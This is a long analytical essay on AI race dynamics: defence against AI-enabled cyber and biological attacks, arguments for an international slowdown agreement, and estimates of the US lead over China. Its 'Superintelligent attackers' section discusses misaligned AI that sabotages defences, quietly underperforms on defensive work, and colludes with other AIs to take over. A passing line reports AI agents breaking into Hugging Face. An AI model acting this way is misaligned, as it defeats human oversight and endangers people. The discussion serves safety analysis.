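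By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is encouraging because attackers were clearly trying. Defenders had found the flaws first, and most sites got through the first few days, although the leak shortened the defenders' head start. But five days is too early to rule out undetected break-ins, and some of the protection came from website owners accepting disruption that they could not accept every week.

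New models also create new periods in which attackers can exploit unrepaired flaws. If a more capable model appears every few months and finds flaws the last one missed, defenders may have to start the next round of repairs before people have installed the previous one. During a takeoff, the rounds would come faster. AI could also write the repairs faster, but it could not make hospitals replace their scanners at the same speed.

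### Engineered pathogens

Disease is harder to defend against than hacking because vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software patches. An attacker can also choose when and where to start. Even very good screening may fail if there are many attempts. If it stops 99% of attacks and there are 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A contagious disease can spread worldwide from a single release, whereas most successful cyberattacks harm a limited number of victims. Deterrence is also weak because, as Buterin noted in *My techno-optimism*, someone could release a virus without anyone knowing who had made it. In 2023, people could already send a genetic design to a laboratory and receive the synthesized material within five days.

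*Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the nonprofit SecureBio told policymakers in July to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, which seems to mean AI that would do for biology what Mythos did for hacking. Anthropic and AE Studio had meanwhile developed an "off switch" for knowledge, such as virology, that can serve both research and attacks. A developer could use such a switch to limit who gets help with dangerous work, but developers in other countries could leave it out.

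A window of six or seven months would help biologists develop tests and treatments. It would be too short to install filters in most of the world's buildings, so installation would have to begin before a dangerous model existed.

Filters and ultraviolet lamps give supporters of d/acc a good answer to the claim that one attacker can beat many defenders. They work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, whether or not anyone catches the attacker. If they bring the average number of new infections per case below 1, a release causes a limited outbreak instead of a pandemic. Attackers could still succeed sometimes, but each success would do much less harm. The equipment also reduces flu and other ordinary diseases, so even a government that doubts AI will ever design a weapon has a reason to buy it.

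Sceptics can reply that an intelligent attacker would choose a disease that the equipment does not stop, such as one spread through food, water or insects. Buterin admits that his measures do not cover "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. He thinks such threats would work too slowly to kill everyone before people had a chance to respond. That is a reason to expect some survivors, but a slow attack could still kill a great many people.

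### Superintelligent attackers

Defences are least likely to hold when the attacker is more capable than the people and AI systems that design them. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) asks who would build the personal AI systems and medical devices that Buterin imagines. In AI 2027's race ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal in time. The leading misaligned systems could buy out or outcompete other developers, then sabotage any defensive project that threatened their plans. Kokotajlo agrees that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could install good defences quickly, but he doubts that such a rival would exist.

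Abram Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people had prepared for. He also doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would help much, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data, and the systems might go wrong in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, doubted that people would build defences early enough. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

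Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful, arguing that people might notice if the leading AI did poor work on defence. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could investigate or retrain it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. The omission would look like an ordinary difference of opinion, because experts often disagree about priorities.

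Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too much during a takeoff, and that making a system safe would delay a careful company by more than three. Davidson thinks six months might be acceptable because an AI takeover would also require physical infrastructure, which takes years to build. If Davidson is right, the world would be much safer if even one company solved alignment, and merging all the companies into one project would be a mistake. This argument counts against Plan B and against the merger that rescues OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

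Several superintelligences would help only if at least one was on people's side. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that misaligned systems might cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might prefer a deal with people, who could offer it a larger share. A third replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that the AI meant to keep it.

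Buterin doubted in 2023 that many competing AIs would stay evenly matched. To keep any one version of Ethereum's software from dominating the network, its community had to work deliberately to bring the largest version's share down from over 70% to under 45%. He thought nobody could make a similar correction once AI systems were more powerful than people.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that the balance depends on how AI progress accelerates. If all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the gap widens. For example, if each system's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its capability, and two systems start at 1.1 and 1, the first will have reached 110 when the second reaches 10. The 10% lead will have become an elevenfold one. A sudden breakthrough could have the same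 effect at once. Defences that could hold off an attacker slightly ahead of the defenders might then be useless.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative to *AI 2027* that showed who would build the defences and when, and how the defences would survive until 2035. He predicted that the attempt would reveal serious problems, but conceded that a real takeover might look more like a messy war than the clean victory in his own story. Buterin's case is strongest if AI systems stay fairly close in ability and some remain trustworthy, and weakest if one misaligned system pulls far ahead before anyone notices.

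Buterin would go beyond defence if superintelligence were only a few years away. In *d/acc*, he says that if liability rules were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so no government could keep its own chips running while others stopped. Buterin calls this a stopgap to give people time to build defences, because a task that needs a supercomputer today might run on a laptop five years later. The scheme would require the main chipmaking countries to cooperate.

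## The case that only an agreement is enough

Buterin's plan to switch off most of the world's AI chips needs the chipmaking countries to cooperate, because a country that kept its own chips running would gain from everyone else's pause. Advocates of an international agreement see the same problem throughout the takeoff. They argue that a lead of months is too short to make superintelligence safe, which takes years, and that a careless rival will overtake a careful leader. They add that a rival might go to war to avoid losing, and that a lone winner would hold dangerous power. Few people make all of these claims, and some who accept most of them still oppose a pause.

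### Years of work and months of lead

Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives one of the few estimates of how much extra time would help. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. If the US spent all of its estimated lead of 4 to 8 months on safety, it would still be 4 to 20 months short of Amodei's figure. To make up the difference by slowing China, it would have to cut Chinese progress to between two-thirds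 and one-sixth of its normal speed. The strongest cyberattacks in *AI 2027* slow DeepCent by 40%, which would be enough only in the most favourable case.

A lead also runs out whether or not the safety work is finished. If that work were equally likely to take any length of time up to three years, an eight-month lead would be long enough in only 22% of cases. Two countries with a working agreement could extend it if the research took longer than they hoped.

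More time is not always useful, however. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not significantly act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this reasoning, an agreement that stopped AI too early could gain many years but leave researchers with little to study.

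Nate Soares, MIRI's president, doubts that ordinary precautions would work even with more time. In comments Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares calls human security measures futile once AI starts improving itself in earnest, and says society should deal with the danger "by just not going there". A leading developer can't achieve this alone, however long its lead, because its decision not to build superintelligence doesn't stop the next developer from building it.

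### The careless follower

According to Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation that is missing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further, concluding that because nobody is willing to stop alone, people have to coordinate to survive.

Amodei applies the argument to countries. Shultz (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei wants any slowdown among American companies to be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, mainly China. He argues that if they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies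 militarily.

Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Shultz also argues that American companies are not preventing misalignment carefully themselves. This weakens the case for an American lead and helps the case for an agreement, because if developers in both countries are careless, each country has a reason to want limits on the other's developers and can offer limits on its own in return.

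A developer that is behind can also be dangerous without overtaking the leader, as DeepCent is in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. So even a leader that uses its lead well needs an agreement, a very good defence or the power to stop everyone else.

### War and concentrated power

Making the leading country's AI safer might frighten its rivals more. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed Washington would be a greater military threat to China than one that might malfunction. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that a large US lead could look to China "like a closing window". Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

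The US could promise not to misuse its advantage, but once it had superintelligence, nobody could hold it to that promise. A rival that expects to be helpless in a year may therefore prefer to fight now, even if it would suffer heavy losses. An agreement can reduce this danger if it keeps either country from gaining a sudden advantage and lets each check on the other.

The *AI 2040* team's claim about concentrated power under Plan C applies even if there is no war and the AI works as intended. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related objection to Amodei's plans for democracies to govern AI together. The institute wants a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition to have the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, with the United Nations involved.

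An agreement between two governments could stop either from dominating the other but still leave each with unchecked power at home. Mowshowitz reports that some opponents object to even preparing for a deal because they fear "international tyranny".

| | Safety needs more time than a lead gives | A careless rival would overtake | A one-sided lead could cause war | A lone winner would be dangerous |
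|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soares and Harms at MIRI | Yes | Yes | Not their main argument | Not their main argument |
| Amodei | He wants a year or two | Yes, if the slowdown exceeds the lead | He worries more about Chinese military dominance | Chiefly if the winner is authoritarian |
| Bauschard | Not his main argument | Partly, since he thinks the US cannot simply stop | Yes | He doubts that the winner would control its AI |

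### Slowing down together or stopping

Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, the US and China keep developing AI, but slowly and under a deal that each can verify. The threat of losing their data centres backs the deal. Researchers use the years or decades gained to study increasingly capable systems before anyone builds superintelligence.

Under Plan S, governments shut down frontier development. MIRI's Technical Governance Team favours something similar. It wants governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt. A government could help build the switch before deciding whether it wanted a halt.

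Plan S's complete stop is easier to check than Plan A's slow pace. Under Plan S, any large training run that inspectors find is a violation, but under Plan A they have to work out whether the run is allowed. Plan A gives up fewer of AI's benefits, so governments might keep to it for longer, and it avoids the problem Amodei describes of having only weak models to study. But it also leaves companies with the staff and equipment to start racing again quickly if the deal collapses.

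### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

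Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day and gives a breakdown for the three companies with the most.

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough estimates because they rely on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Besides the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signatories included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind; and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Elon Musk's xAI was the main absence.

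The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect competition to prevent a voluntary slowdown. It is weaker evidence that they think only an agreement can work, because people could sign it without deciding whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when one would be needed, but that not having a plan would be negligent. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted to start with stronger domestic transparency rules, though he thought they could not solve an international race.

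Soares found the letter too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the vague wording, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

### What company leaders said

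The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI and that doing so was "in everyone's interest". Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. Altman also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to build defences against new capabilities.

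In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post called "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

Amodei published his essay on September 12. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

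These leaders know better than outsiders how competition affects their decisions. But the claim that nobody can slow down alone is also convenient for a company that does not want to slow down. State requirements for outside audits would not have needed China's consent, but Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for them.

OpenAI's conduct also shows that the claim is too strong if taken literally. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company briefly paused some of its model training without waiting for its rivals. A pause of a year or two, with no accident to justify it to investors, would be much harder.

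### What Amodei asks for

Amodei wants AI to keep advancing, but slowly enough for companies to align and safeguard their models and for outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three parts, which can happen in any order: outside evaluators working within companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

He asks each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same continuing access that employees have. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that it offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic can remove sensitive security or commercial details but cannot suppress a finding because it is unfavourable.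 Vonk points out that Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and writes their contract.

Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants governments to make such agreements legal. He also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company.

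Amodei asks the US to tighten chip controls on China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also asks for action against distillation, much as Anthropic did in May. He thinks these measures could widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, which would give American companies more room to slow down.

The US and other democracies would meanwhile try to reach agreements with China. These could range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI, though Amodei thinks the strongest of these is unlikely.

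China is therefore supposed to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind. Its commerce ministry rejected the essay, and *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calling the argument contradictory. Amodei could reply that rivals often negotiate while competing. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline requires much less of either country than a speed limit would.

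Amodei accepts much of the case for an agreement but not its conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes American legislation instead, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. Most of his plan can begin without China, but it can slow the US only as far as its lead over China allows.

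### An agreement can fail too

One country might cheat. Suppose both agree to develop AI at a tenth of the normal speed, and one runs a secret project at a fifth of the normal speed. The secret project gains a tenth of a month of normal progress every month, so it needs five years to build a six-month lead. If the agreement is a complete halt, the same project needs only two and a half years, because the honest country makes no progress. Inspectors would have years to find the project in either case, but the agreement would still depend on their finding it. The project would also speed up if it automated its own research, or if better algorithms let it do more with its hidden chips.

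josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, surveys methods that countries could use to check on each other, including some that need no help from the country being watched. The accompanying scenario begins after a "warning shot", a serious incident that persuades governments to act. If governments wait for such an incident, they may have little time left to build a system of inspection, and some war games about AI have ended in shutdowns that came very late.

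A deal that collapses could also leave the US worse off than no deal. If American companies slow down while they are ahead and Chinese companies use the time to catch up, the US cannot get its lead back when China withdraws. It could then no longer carry out the slowdown it might have managed alone. Advocates of a deal can answer that a shared slowdown would at least have produced safety research that both countries could use, and that the lead might have disappeared anyway.

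Negotiations take time, and a government that waited for a treaty before regulating its own companies could easily reach the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation, with neither a treaty nor regulation. This objection applies more to waiting for an agreement than to seeking one, and the AI Futures Project answers it by proposing to start with domestic law.

Mowshowitz thinks AI companies invest so little in safety that moving more staff and money into it would be in their own interest. In the December commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Neither point shows that the US could safely build superintelligence alone, but both count against using China as a reason to do nothing.

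### The premises that both sides share

"We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Gao, the OpenAI researcher, also assumes that nobody will stop alone, but he concludes that the countries have to coordinate. They disagree about whether China would keep an agreement and whether losing to China is worse than losing control of AI.

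Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects that advocates concede too much by framing AI development as a race. An advocate who tells Washington that slowing down without a deal means defeat has accepted most of Bessent's argument. If the talks then fail, officials who believed the advocate have a strong reason to hurry. The framing can also make a rival's haste seem inevitable, even though it depends partly on what the US does.

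Bauschard questions what a country would win. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or energy, and an advantage in one of these may not decide a war. He also notices an inconsistency in Amodei's essay, which describes AI as powerful enough to escape human control when the topic is safety, but as an obedient weapon when the topic is China.

Advocates of an agreement share most of their premises with people who want to use a lead, and some with people who simply want to race.

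| Premise | Who else accepts it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research could make AI progress extremely fast | Supporters of burning the lead or sabotaging rivals | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Caution slows a developer down | Supporters of burning the lead, and people who want to race | Huang |
| A rival will keep going unless someone stops it | Amodei and Bessent | People who expect China to slow down if the US does |
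| Arriving first could bring lasting dominance | Supporters of Plan B or a US national project | Bauschard, and Buterin if defences are good |
| Extra time can make AI much safer | Supporters of burning the lead | People who think that superintelligence cannot be made safe |

The third premise is the main reason an agreement seems necessary, and it is also the one a government can influence without a treaty. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, or if Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, a US slowdown might not lead to defeat. Neither would help if making AI safe takes ten years. If it takes one year, whether the US needs a deal or can rely on its lead depends on how many months ahead it is and how many of those months would remain once it slowed down.

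## How large the lead is, and whether it survives a slowdown

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about two months to most of a year, partly because people measure different things. Some compare released models. Others try to compare the best models inside the companies, which outsiders mostly cannot see. A lead can also mean more computing power, which helps a developer build its next models faster. The US can be far ahead on one measure and only slightly ahead on another.

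Each path to safety without an agreement depends on a particular lead.

| Path | The lead that matters |
|---|---|
| One company slows down alone | Its internal models, compared with those of every other developer, including domestic ones |
| A government slows all its developers | The country's best internal models, compared with the best foreign ones |
| A state holds its rivals back | Computing power |
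| Competition raises safety standards | Released models, where a small gap between companies helps |
| Defenders repair weaknesses first | The time between a restricted model and the first similar one that attackers can use |

A leader with more computing power than its rivals can also use it to catch up again after slowing down, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

### Released models

The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind the best closed models. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which was September 1, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

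The 93 days include time that passed after the open model's release. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says customers could already use the model through Moonshot's online service on October 23, which would make the lag at release only 52 days.

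Other methods mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can handle. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
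| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, December 3, 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap between the last two rows is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. If followers do this more than leaders, they are further behind in ordinary use than the public rankings suggest.

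The measured lead also depends on the index. Willison reports that on another Artificial Analysis index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

These figures compare open models with closed ones. They are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the US, based on the fact that the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. The true gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better model that it kept closed. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, which is in the same range as most of the figures in the table.

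The gap has not steadily widened or narrowed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models from different periods on the benchmarks of their time, with the best result set to 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In Raschka's data, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

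### The race between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. In the October scores that Willison reports, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the companies change places on the leaderboards every month.

*AI 2027* had expected a bigger gap, with the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, found that the top American companies were about zero to two months apart. One reader objected that even this was too definite, because the companies had focused on different things and were ahead in different areas. The smaller gap supports Max Harms's objection that the leading companies would stay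 close together.

A company two months ahead can pause for at most two months before a domestic rival catches up, but OpenBrain's safety work took three months. On these figures, no American company could carry out Plan C alone, at least judging by released models. If a law slowed all of them, they could still use the larger American lead over China for safety work.

### Models that companies have not released

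The plans for burning the lead depend mainly on the lead in internal models, for which there is very little data. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If so, the lead also depends on how long each side uses its models internally before release. Suppose an American company releases a model three months before a Chinese company releases an equally capable one. If the American company had used its model internally for three months and the Chinese company for one, the American company reached that capability five months earlier (3 + 3 − 1).

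Nobody outside the companies knows the right numbers for this calculation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's check speculated that the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies did. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back for longer than that. As models become more dangerous, companies may hold more of them back, which would make comparisons of released models a less reliable guide to who is ahead.

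Internal models also affect how much progress a month's lead represents. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts earlier. They now think AI that can replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027.

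When a developer works at double speed, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. If Chinese developers were still working at the old speed, Anthropic could halve its own speed and keep its lead. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 was, so Moonshot has probably sped up too, using either its own AI or American models.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. This advantage may be hard to match, because it requires a lot of users and copying another model's answers is not a full substitute.

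### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the largest AI data centres in China, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei does not publish the site's capacity, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images by counting the cooling units on the buildings and estimating how much heat these could remove. This gave a power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. Three of the buildings seemed to be running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips. These would have the computing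 power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips.

The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the Huawei site could have 3% to 12% of its capacity. Even the high end leaves a big gap, and Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei site.

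One building site is a poor measure of a country's computing power, since a developer can use several. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares total production instead, and projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The US lead over China can't be read directly from that ratio, because Nvidia sells to many countries, China has other chipmakers, and Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips abroad. *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips that way.

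A lead in chips does not translate directly into a lead in time. Chinese developers with far fewer chips have released models only a few months behind American ones, so they must be using their chips very efficiently, getting a lot of help from American work, or both. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo still expects the American advantage in computing power to keep the US ahead for the foreseeable future unless something changes.

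This lead in chips should also survive a slowdown better than a lead in models. If a law made American companies use most of their chips to serve customers, they would still earn money and have reason to buy more chips. They could later move those chips back to research. A long, complete pause might shrink the lead, because investors could stop paying for data centres meant for training.

### How a lead leaks away

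Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead often speeds up the competition, citing cases in which AI knowledge spread quickly.

Some knowledge of how to build AI spread because companies published it. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used that design to overtake Google. Knowledge moves in both directions between the US and China. DeepSeek built versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.

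A company can also help its rivals without publishing its methods. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which everyone could see that Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents was paying off, and many others then invested in them too.

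Distillation is a more direct way to copy a model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The scale of the collection shows how much these companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models.

Distillation requires access to a model, so a company can prevent it by keeping the model internal, but the model can still be stolen. Arbel and Tokson think AI models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because private companies keep them in networked data centres. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. This probably does more to keep American companies level with each other than to help China, since staff can easily move between companies in San Francisco.

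Some technological leads last for decades, such as the West's in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest circuits. Arbel and Tokson explain that these leads rest on factories, huge investments and practical skills that can't be learned from a paper. By this reasoning, a lead in AI algorithms is likely to be the first to disappear and a lead in chips the last. A state that wants a durable lead is therefore right to concentrate on chips, but a pause in model development would rely on its lead in algorithms, which is more fragile.

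### Would slowing the US slow China?

Leakage shrinks the American lead, but it may also make a slowdown safer, because Chinese developers would then have less to copy. Kokotajlo calls Chinese progress "parasitic" on American progress. He thinks the most effective way to slow Chinese AI may be for the US to slow its own.

If the leader is 6 months ahead and drops to half speed, a follower that works independently at full speed gains half a month every month and catches up in 12 months. If 60% of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, that part halves while the other 40% continues as before, so the follower runs at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 of its normal speed. It then gains only 0.2 months every month and needs 30 months to catch up.

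More generally, let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the fraction of normal speed at which the leader continues, and *d* the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. The follower catches up after *L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) months. For a six-month lead, this gives:

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Leader at half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|
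| 0% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 30% | 17 months | 9 months |
| 60% | 30 months | 15 months |
| 90% | 120 months | 60 months |

A leader gains the same total delay by stopping completely as by going at half speed. In the 60% row, a leader that stops has 15 months before the follower arrives. A leader at half speed has 30 months, but makes 15 months of normal progress in that time, so it is also delayed by 15 months. The total delay is *L* / (1 − *d*) in either case. The leader's speed only determines how that delay is spread out, which is what the earlier argument for slowing down late is about.

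The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. With a lead of four to eight months, the formula implies that between a third and two thirds of Chinese progress depends on the US. The project does not give this share, and its one-year estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Kokotajlo also made a rough guess about a mild slowdown. American companies might use half of their computing power for research and training, and he thinks a law limiting this to 20% might slow their progress by 25–50%. The half-speed column shows the 50% end of that range. At three quarters of normal speed, a leader with a six-month lead over a 60% dependent follower would have five years before the follower caught up.

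### Why the follower might not slow down

The formula assumes that the follower slows as soon as the leader does. But a follower that is six months behind still has six months of the leader's existing work to learn from, and it might continue at full speed until it has used this up. In the example, it would then catch up in 12 months instead of 30, just as an independent follower would.

China would find it harder to overtake the US than to catch up. With nothing left to copy, it would run at 40% of its normal speed, slower than a leader at half speed. The US might therefore lose its lead in a slowdown without China moving ahead. That would satisfy someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance, but the US would lose the margin it needed for safety work, and a careless Chinese project could reach dangerous capabilities at the same time. If the US stopped completely, even a follower at 40% speed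 would eventually pass it.

The follower can also change its methods. A company that copies because it is easier may do its own research when it has to. Arbel and Tokson note that a shortage of computing power has already pushed Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. A follower that gets 60% of its progress from copying today could get a much smaller share that way after a year of American restraint, especially if AI had started doing its research.

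*America First* also raises the possibility that American companies could delay releasing new capabilities while continuing to make progress internally. Chinese companies would have less to distil, and the US would keep its lead. This would do little for safety by itself, because the companies would still be developing the most dangerous models at full speed, and fewer outsiders would know what those models could do.

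Slowing down works well in combination with blocking the copying. If the US could stop all the copying, the follower in the example would run at 40% speed whatever the leader did, and a leader at half speed would slowly increase its lead. This again assumes that the follower found nothing to replace what it had been copying.

### An accidental test

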